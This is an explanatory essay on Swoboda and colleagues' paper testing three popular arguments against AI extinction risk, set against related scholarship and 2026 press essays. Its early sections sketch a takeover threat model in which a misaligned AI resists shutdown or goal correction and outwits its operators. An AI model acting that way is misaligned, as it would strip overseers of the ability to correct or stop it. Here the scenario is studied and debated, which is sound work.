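# "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" by Torben Swoboda and co-authors: aims, method and verdict

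## The paper, its authors and the gap it set out to fill

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, is a philosophy paper that examines three replies to the warning that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Several prominent scientists have given this warning in recent years, and other prominent people have replied, mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, that it is far-fetched or itself harmful. The seven authors wrote out each of the three replies as numbered premises leading to a conclusion, then asked whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.

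The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings, so working on those failings is enough. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can cause the worst harm. Swoboda and colleagues grant that all three raise important considerations but find in none of them "compelling reasons to discount or deprioritize" existential risk from AI. This verdict leaves open how large the risk is.

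### Two routes to extinction

Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. Philosophers usually define the term more broadly, and Toby Ord, for instance, also includes a permanent collapse of civilization and an irreversible dystopia. The paper follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Such a system would be more capable than artificial general intelligence, which does well across about as wide a range of tasks as a person does.

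The authors describe two ways in which AI might lead to extinction. In the first, people use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological and chemical ones. This would not require AI more intelligent than humans. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Similar methods might work for pathogens. Large language models could also give step-by-step help to people without the relevant training, and gene synthesis keeps getting cheaper, so a small group or even one person might produce a devastating bioweapon. The authors call this route accident and misuse, though all their examples are of misuse.

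The other route gets more attention in the literature and does not require a malicious actor. An AI system ends up with goals that conflict with what people want, which is known as misalignment, and becomes too capable for anyone to correct. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the reasoning in five steps.

It begins with the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found he could not eat. A developer who gives an AI system an objective faces the same danger, because the objective may leave out things the developer cares about.

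The next claim is that some intermediate goals will help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that is: staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving its cognitive abilities and keeping its present goal intact. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. It does not assume a survival instinct. A machine that no longer runs cannot finish any task, so almost any task gives it a reason to keep running.

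The third step concerns speed. In 1965 I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Each improved version would be better at making the next improvement, so within a fairly short time the machine might be far more intelligent than any human.

Then people use the system on a real problem and discover that it isn't doing what they intended. They try to shut it down or change its goal, but it resists because staying on and keeping its goal both help it achieve that goal.

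Finally, if the intelligence explosion has already happened, the system's resistance succeeds. A superintelligent system would plan, persuade and find weaknesses in other systems far better than its operators, so it could foresee and block their attempts to regain control.

Much of this chain depends on the intelligence explosion. A badly specified system that resists correction may be dangerous, but its operators can probably still deal with it as long as they are more capable than it is. The chain also requires the bad goal to survive as the system grows more intelligent, which the authors do not address. They sketch the argument roughly in prose, without the premise-by-premise test they apply to its critics. Two earlier philosophy papers did test versions of it, and they bear directly on the authors' reason for writing.

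### Authors and publication

Six of the seven authors work in philosophy. Torben Swoboda, Lode Lauwaert, Andrew Rebera and Ann-Katrien Oimann are at the Institute of Philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium. Swoboda also works at Vlerick Business School, and Rebera and Oimann also work at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Bartlomiej Chomanski is at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, and Carina Prunkl is at Utrecht University. The seventh, Risto Uuk, works in KU Leuven's sociology department and at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI existential risk and called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI training.

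The journal version declares no competing interests and no funding. Readers should still know that one of the authors is on the staff of the institute, which has a stake in this debate, and that the paper finds against the institute's critics. The affiliation doesn't count against the reasoning, which the authors set out in a form that anyone can check.

Swoboda and colleagues posted the preprint in January 2025. The journal version came out online on 25 November 2025 and then as article 7 in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*, a peer-reviewed journal. Swoboda and Lauwaert are the corresponding authors. Utrecht University's repository kept its copy under embargo until 25 May 2026.

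The visible changes between the preprint and the journal version are small. The abstracts are identical, and both misname Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI unit, as "Dennis". The journal's reference list omits a 2024 article by de Lima and colleagues on AI and biological threats, which the preprint had cited to show that talk of existential risk does not always involve an all-powerful machine. It adds a 2025 report on extinction risk by RAND, the American research organization.

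### Was there a gap?

Swoboda and colleagues wrote the paper because they found hardly any scholarly publications that rigorously developed the case against AI existential risk. Those who take the risk seriously had made their case both in public and in scholarly work. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Hassabis called that year for an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written books on the subject, and a research field was growing. The objections had come from people just as well known. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the worry at a conference in June 2023. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the claim was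 "very unlikely and speculative". The authors thought nobody had subjected these objections to ordinary academic criticism.

They name one substantial exception. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for the risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. From these premises, defenders of the argument conclude that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

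Müller and Cannon object that the argument for existential risk from AI is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise about losing control relies on general intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

So Müller and Cannon try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes drop them, and a far more intelligent machine should be able to do the same. If it has only instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes hard to explain, since a superhuman chess program has no information about the world outside the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. To threaten anyone, it would have to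 work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They see no principled reason why a system capable of this reasoning could not also conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Defenders could rescue the argument with an extra assumption, perhaps that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine might see what is right and have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that either assumption would need its own defense. A simpler answer is that orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Humans sometimes revise their goals, which shows that a superintelligent system might abandon a bad one. Someone worried about risk can accept that, as long as the system might also keep the bad goal. Müller and Cannon conclude only that there is "as yet" no sound argument, allow that they may be wrong, and call existential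 risk from AI worth investigating.

Swoboda and colleagues don't mention orthogonality in the five steps of their sketch, but the steps depend on something like it. The Midas problem would not persist if a superintelligent system reliably noticed and corrected a badly specified goal.

The list of exceptions should have included a second paper, Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Philosophical Studies* published it online in May 2024, eight months before Swoboda and colleagues' preprint. Of Thorstad's work, they cite only a blog post.

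Thorstad's complaint is about growth rates. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further:

d*I*/d*t* = optimization power / recalcitrance

If the system does the work itself, optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially, which can still be quite slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Growth is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. On Bostrom's figures, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

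Bostrom supports the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, and supposes that each doubling took roughly the same effort. Thorstad answers with economists' estimates that the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Improvement also got harder in medicine, where new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the intelligence of AI systems grows more slowly than the capacity of the hardware they run on.

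These figures come from research by humans, and the hardware series stops in 2014, so they cannot show what happens once AI systems do much of the research. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is plainly false, but uses the evidence to put the burden of proof on its defenders. Without an explosion, anyone who fears extinction also needs to explain how an AI system would get ahead of all its rivals, how fairly ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could be enough to destroy humanity, and why prevention has to start now rather than a generation later.

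Other academics had expressed skepticism before Thorstad, Müller and Cannon did. Thorstad cites a number of them, many writing in 2012 and one as early as 1964, who doubted that general intelligence is a coherent idea or that machines would reach the human level any time soon.

A literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, gives a rough measure of how scarce such work is. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and narrowed the rest to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

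Critical voices were "the stark exception" in this literature, which supports Swoboda and colleagues. Bareis and colleagues suspect that the critics publish elsewhere, in journals the two databases do not cover. They also judge that many of the papers they did find make bold claims for the risk without substantiating them. Some assume that machines will eventually become conscious, others calculate probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model, and almost none considers the chips, money and politics on which any future AI depends.

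Readers have reason for some caution about the review, because the reviewers want attention moved to present harms and do not say how many of the 81 papers have which fault. Readers must therefore take "many" on trust. The search terms also favored papers that use the vocabulary of existential risk, so the search could easily have missed a philosopher who argued that human-level AI is a long way off without mentioning catastrophe or extinction. The reviewers still found several skeptics besides Thorstad. Johnson and Verdicchio complain that futurists are free to present misleading scenarios. Hyde rejects longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to people in the far future, as "utter folly". Leggett argues that the corporate market is already a machine out of human control.

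The asymmetry was real in early 2025, but Swoboda and colleagues overstated it. There were academic skeptics, some of them rigorous, but they had mostly not examined the objections that newspaper readers would recognize. Müller, Cannon and Thorstad question whether the argument for extinction works at all. The Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty are largely about where attention and money should go, so even if everything in Thorstad's paper is right, it doesn't settle whether either argument is good.

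Scholarly debate has picked up since then. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper that is half philosophical and half empirical, defends the singularity hypothesis against "recent philosophical criticisms". The version it defends is milder than the one Thorstad attacks. It predicts a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, and the abstract doesn't mention machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, starts from a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then classifies the ways humanity might survive. Critics responded, and the replies to them address issues close to those in the Checkpoints Argument. *AI Survival Stories* answers the hope that humans might deter a hostile AI by arguing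 that deterrence requires some comparability of power between the two sides, which may not exist if the AI is superintelligent.

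## How the authors selected and reconstructed the arguments

People who dismiss AI existential risk in the press seldom state their premises. A scientist might tell an interviewer that the worry is a distraction, or an executive might say that somebody would simply turn the machine off. Swoboda and colleagues had to reconstruct such remarks as arguments before they could test them.

### From remarks to premises

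Swoboda and co-authors began by collecting statements, mostly from opinion pieces, interviews and blogs. For the Distraction Argument, they drew on a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and on remarks by Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Much of the material for the Argument from Human Frailty comes from a page of expert reactions that the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published in May 2023. The shortest version of the Checkpoints Argument comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*, which considers an all-powerful Doomsday Computer and advises "don't build one".

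The authors then grouped remarks that seemed to make similar arguments, described the shared reasoning in prose, and rewrote it as a numbered list. They labelled each line as either a premise or a conclusion drawn from earlier lines. Last, they asked whether the argument's conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are true.

An argument can be valid without being sound. An example is "Every bird can fly, and penguins are birds. Therefore, penguins can fly." This argument is valid because nobody can accept both premises and consistently reject the conclusion, but it isn't sound because the first premise is false. The same argument about having feathers instead of being able to fly is both valid and sound.

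Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if all this is true, then so is my conclusion". The reconstructions of the Distraction Argument and the Argument from Human Frailty both contain such a premise, so a doubt about whether the reasons support the conclusion becomes a doubt about whether that premise is true. This is useful because it makes the weak step easy to see. The Checkpoints Argument has no such premise, so its conclusion may not follow. Swoboda and colleagues say they will assess all three arguments for validity as well as soundness, but they never explicitly say whether the arguments are valid.

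### Why these three

The authors chose arguments that they believe to be "the most popular and frequently cited or implied" and that scholars had largely ignored. They acknowledge that other arguments exist. But they report no systematic search or count, so the claim about popularity rests on their own reading. They take the label "AI risk skepticism" from a 2023 survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, which they could have used as a starting point, but they do not mention using it to select the arguments.

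*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) illustrates how arguments might be counted. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. Two models worked separately on each task and a third merged the results. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic, and the models sorted the reasoning behind those 87 into 38 mechanisms. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another six arguments relied on the idea that AI, being designed rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would lead it to harm anyone.

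Neither idea is among the three that Swoboda and colleagues examine, which is some, though not very strong, evidence against their selection. Podcast guests with an hour or more to talk about technology are not typical of the press, and a tally of optimists and pessimists could easily undercount the Distraction Argument because someone can make it without forecasting anything.

### Charity, and whose arguments these are

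Swoboda and colleagues offer "a plausible reconstruction of a line of thought". They say they are less concerned with "exegetic accuracy", meaning fidelity to what particular people said. They name critics only as illustrations and attribute no premise to any of them. There is a good case for this approach, because an argument's soundness does not depend on who made it, and a reader who finds the argument tempting can learn from seeing why it fails, even if no critic has put it exactly that way.

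Textbooks on argumentation usually ask for more than a plausible reading. Under the principle of charity, a critic should choose the strongest reading of an argument that its author could have meant, because refuting a weak version doesn't refute the strong one. The same principle guides the choice of unstated premises, which most everyday arguments have. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise in the reasoning behind 76% of the podcast conclusions.

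The authors practice the principle in places, though the paper never invokes it. They supply premises that the press remarks lack. One is that people have reasons unrelated to extinction for working on human failings, and the authors support it by pointing to technology ethics and similar fields. They also suggest that researchers working separately might together create a danger for which none of them is to blame, then reply on the defender's behalf that combining results carelessly is itself a human failing. They grant that this reply has merit before they answer it.

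Swoboda and co-authors are less charitable about the conclusion of the Argument from Human Frailty, which they reconstruct as the claim that there is "little need to devote significant resources" to scenarios such as an AI takeover. By their own summary, the press remarks support the weaker claim that human failings are the more urgent problem. They reasonably call the stronger claim ambitious and find it unsupported, but this doesn't count against a critic who holds only the weaker one.

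There is also a risk that nobody holds the reconstructed argument as a whole. For the Argument from Human Frailty, the authors cite Hinton on the danger of misuse by a rogue political actor, but he is one of the best-known people warning about extinction. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, made the remark about turning computers off. By 2023 he had come to describe AI as an existential risk himself, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. Combining such remarks can produce an argument that can be refuted without refuting any actual critic's position. The authors concede in their conclusion that they may have missed "the nuanced positions of individual critics" and invite others to do better.

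Koçak and colleagues, by contrast, assign every premise to a speaker and mark the ones the speaker left unsaid. They assume only that speakers intend their reasoning to be coherent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues add the premise he left out, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, expects AI to improve gradually and expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

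With the premises assigned, we can see that the two disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether past countermeasures are any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, so attribution is feasible, at least where speakers talk at length. However, Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether any premise is true, and testing premises is the purpose of the paper by Swoboda and colleagues.

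### Extinction only

The authors also had to clarify the vocabulary, because people on both sides of the debate use it loosely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who criticizes the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, harm to individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who takes the risk seriously, does much the same with "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat". The authors settle on extinction because most of these people seem to have that outcome in mind.

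Ord, whose definition is wider, told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the "most striking and most graspable" form of existential risk. Focusing on extinction also avoids a dispute about values, because whether any humans are left alive is a plainer question than how much value the future would lose. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by that loss of value, and that this depends on ethical assumptions most people don't share.

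But the narrow definition excludes the permanent collapse and the dystopia that Ord includes, so AI systems could keep people alive and powerless forever without causing an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts extinction as a useful concept but notes that analysts are at least as concerned about other outcomes that would be similarly bad. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also count near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out the milder case in which AI systems hold political power but people still run their own private lives.

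Killing everyone is also much harder than causing a catastrophe, and the 2025 RAND report in the journal version's reference list examines that difficulty. In the forecast *AI 2027*, as quoted by Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone by releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and then still needs drones to hunt down people in bunkers and submarines. The probability of extinction can't be higher than the probability of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, and may be a good deal lower, so figures for one don't carry over to the other. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but their answers don't show how much of that probability was for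 extinction.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affects the Distraction Argument. If it includes permanent dystopia, mass surveillance and misinformation could be early stages of such a catastrophe, and people working to reduce them are already working on existential risk. Present harms and existential risk seem most like competing concerns when only extinction counts.

### What the three conclusions claim

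The conclusion of the Distraction Argument is about the effects of talking about existential risk from AI, and the conclusion of the Argument from Human Frailty is about the use of resources. Only the Checkpoints Argument is directly about the risk itself. Its conclusion is that humans can prevent an existential catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

All three conclusions are compatible with the risk being real. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone could still accept that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software, that work on human failings is the best remedy, and that people are able to prevent disaster but might fail to do so. The Checkpoints Argument also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the idea of superintelligence is coherent, that superintelligence might emerge and that its goals might conflict with human values.

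Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic experts pair by pair and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. For existential risk, about 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts and only 11% were about values. The Checkpoints Argument is the only one of the three whose conclusion bears directly on the disagreements about causes and forecasts.

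### What the selection leaves out

*AI Survival Stories* provides a way to see the gaps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive into four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals.

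The philosophers treat these as successive layers of protection, and destruction requires all four to fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. An optimist who loses the argument about one layer can still rely on the others, so it matters how many layers a critic examines.

The Checkpoints Argument covers the ban and the off switch. Swoboda and colleagues do not cover scientific barriers or harmless goals, though many optimists rely on one or the other.

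The boldest claim about scientific barriers is that superintelligence is impossible or even incoherent. Intelligence involves many capacities, such as learning, reasoning and using language, and these may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. *AI Survival Stories* contains two replies. Bostrom's is to imagine a mind with ordinary human thoughts that runs a trillion times faster. The other is that millions of AI systems at roughly the human level, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, could be dangerous without any superintelligence. More modest skeptics say only that superintelligence is a long way off. This does little to reassure Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, because they consider a period of a few thousand years.

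Another omitted objection is that nobody can test or quantify the risk. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of this objection. It argues that forecasts may be reasonable up to about five years ahead, but that the accuracy of longer forecasts is so hard to judge that they are nearly useless for policy. It also argues that any estimate should start from a base rate of zero, since humanity has never gone extinct. The point about forecasts counts against anyone who gives a precise percentage. The base rate shows much less, because any species that still exists has never gone extinct, however high its risk. Even if nobody can measure the risk from AI, it could still be large.

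The omission of the harmless-goals argument is the oddest, because the paper's introduction quotes Mitchell relying on it. If people built a superintelligent system, she told *El País*, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". In the next sentence she said that the focus on existential threats takes attention from more important things. Swoboda and colleagues made an argument out of the second remark but never returned to the first. This might be because they were interested in neglected arguments, and Müller and Cannon had already asked in a journal whether a highly intelligent machine would keep a terrible goal. But the authors do not give that reason.

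### A test on the essays of autumn 2026

Swoboda and colleagues drew mostly on the press of 2023 and 2024. A new wave of skeptical essays appeared after September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Essays by three of the writers who objected are a small sample, but Swoboda and colleagues could not have had them in mind when they made their selection.

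Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, gives three reasons not to worry. One is that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. Mitchell makes the same point, which falls outside the three arguments. Another is that people could fight back if such an AI attacked, partly with comparably powerful AI systems on their side. This resembles the Checkpoints Argument, but the paper's reply, that a superintelligence would outwit the humans trying to stop it, doesn't address defenders that are themselves superintelligent. The idea is not obscure, since LeCun makes a similar appeal to friendly AI systems.

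Franzen's other reason is that people who use AI to hurt people are the greater danger. This is close to the Argument from Human Frailty, but Franzen sees great value in international cooperation on the dangers of advanced AI and does not conclude that those dangers deserve few resources. This difference supports the worry about charity. Misuse is also one of the two routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe, so it is not by itself a reason to doubt existential risk.

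Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer helped inspire the Checkpoints Argument, but he has a longer list of objections. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander quotes the first of Pinker's arguments in full in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker argues that doomsayers treat intelligence as a quantity one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine, when any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just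 short of the human level. Alexander has the better record here, since he predicted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple failures in arithmetic, while Pinker guessed they would not. However, better scores don't refute Pinker's separate point that the need for experiments limits what a machine can learn.

Pinker had earlier complained that stories of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, according to the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. This complaint resembles the podcast argument about missing drives, and it fits none of the three reconstructions. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, attributes at least two more arguments to the November essay. The first is that AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce protects against disaster,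 which belongs with the Checkpoints Argument. The second dismisses estimates of extinction as "moods with decimal points" and belongs with the objection that nobody can quantify the risk.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is the hardest to place. He writes that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so journalists accept what those men say about the dangers without asking where it comes from. The Distraction Argument also objects to the influence of tech executives, but on the grounds that present harms are neglected as a result. Ball's objection is about whom the public should believe, so it would stand even if present harms were not neglected.

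Alexander responds to people who suspect a corporate plot by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The second point doesn't count against Ball's view, because he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. The first is a stronger objection to his view, and Ball supplies some of the evidence for it. He traces the warnings to Bostrom's 2014 book, to Stephen Hawking and to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leaders of a research institute. Bostrom is a philosopher, Hawking was a physicist, and Soares and Yudkowsky want nobody to build superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be speaking for the companies trying to build it.

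## The Distraction Argument: does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The Distraction Argument is the easiest of the three to check against events because it makes a causal claim. If talk of extinction takes attention from biased software and deepfakes, we should see less attention to those harms, perhaps in new laws, in grants or in what people say worries them.

The best-known version of the Distraction Argument is an editorial that *Nature* published in June 2023, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors complained that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race one another, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The same month, Gebru called warnings of extinction a diversion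 by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In a March 2024 blog post, Thorstad added that political leaders use the subject to cover their failure to deal with the problems AI already causes.

Thorstad doesn't treat distraction as a reason to ignore the risk. *Blog update*, which summarizes the series the post belongs to, says work on existential risk has "important benefits but also identifiable harms", and lists four harms: distraction, surveillance, delayed technology and inequality. The argument has also reached scholarly journals. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about extinction divert attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly, and that tech leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on ethics.

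### Four effects, three questions

Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into two premises. The first says that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Tech executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.

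The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the 2024 AI Index report. But the authors know of no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rapid development that followed made more people afraid. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and the risk of extinction. This is a good reply, although talk of all-powerful machines could still have contributed a little even if ChatGPT explains most of the rise.

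Executives are prominent in the debate too. Several signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, but so did academics, politicians and others with no company to protect. The authors attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had, and note that tobacco and energy companies also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. That comparison explains the prominence, but not why some AI executives play up the dangers of their own product, which is what made critics suspicious.

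Swoboda and co-authors find little sign that companies are steering discussion toward the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that restrictive agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to suppress talk of danger in general. Neither case shows much about what companies tell legislators. Better evidence comes from Mollman (2023), who reported in *Fortune* that Gomez, the head of Cohere, thought fears of extinction were distracting people from "real risks with this technology". Clegg argued along similar lines at Meta, so senior people in at least two AI companies were making the Distraction Argument themselves.

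For politicians, Swoboda and co-authors cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in September 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Newsom said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked smaller, specialized models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

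The authors still allow that some distraction is possible. Companies could cause it by talking only about abstract future systems and explicitly playing down current harms, and legislators could cause it by regulating companies only once AI reaches some future level of capability. The two concerns can also lead people to favor different remedies. Someone worried about current systems might prioritize removing bias and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing.

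### What the reply proves

The argument is valid, but its first premise is easy to refute because it joins four claims with "and", so it is false if any one of them is false. A critic who believes only that politicians are regulating the wrong AI could drop the other three effects and still reach the conclusion, if this effect is enough to distract by itself. Swoboda and colleagues in practice test these shorter arguments by taking the effects one at a time. Their third question belongs to the second premise, though, because if an effect exists and talk of extinction causes it, that part of the first premise is true whether or not the effect distracts anyone.

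The conclusion also leaves unclear how much distraction there is. The authors come close to granting it if a little distraction is enough, but they are right that the critics haven't shown a significant amount. They say the conclusion "lacks empirical support", which is weaker than saying it is false. Attention to present harms grew after 2022, but so did attention to almost everything about AI, and attention to those harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

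The distraction argument is also missing a premise. Calling something a distraction implies that it matters less than what it draws attention from. Interrupting a meeting to report a fire takes attention from the agenda, but it is justified if the building is burning. Similarly, if the chance of extinction is substantial, it may be right to move some attention toward it, even if work on biased software suffers. The critics therefore need to show that the risk is small, or at least that it gets more attention than it deserves.

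### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Swoboda and his co-authors rely heavily on a December 2023 study by Erich Grunewald for evidence about what happened. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. He had noticed that both sides made claims about distraction without checking them. He looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding and the parallel with environmentalism, covering the months before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news.

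The Biden order was evidence against distraction, as were bipartisan bills in Congress on issues such as deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit was evidence for it, since three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gave this less weight because an international summit has reason to focus on global dangers. Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding organizations that work on those harms, and ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to such efforts.

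Grunewald estimated from the search data that when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. A rise of that size would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. For most other topics, the estimated effect could not be distinguished from zero.

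These estimates assume that nothing outside the model moves interest in both subjects together. Grunewald calls this assumption unrealistic and the result weak evidence. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI. Foundations can take months to change their priorities, so a study finished in December could have missed a later fall in funding. Grunewald claims only that the five strands of evidence together give some reason to doubt the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues are less careful when they write that he shows policy and public debate are not ignoring current harms.

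In the same study, Grunewald concludes that the question isn't important. He reasons that people who disagree about how big the risks are will probably never agree about what counts as a distraction, and that if they agreed about the risks, they would have little left to argue about.

### The headline experiments

In April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi published a direct test of public opinion, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered all three, meaning they filed their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

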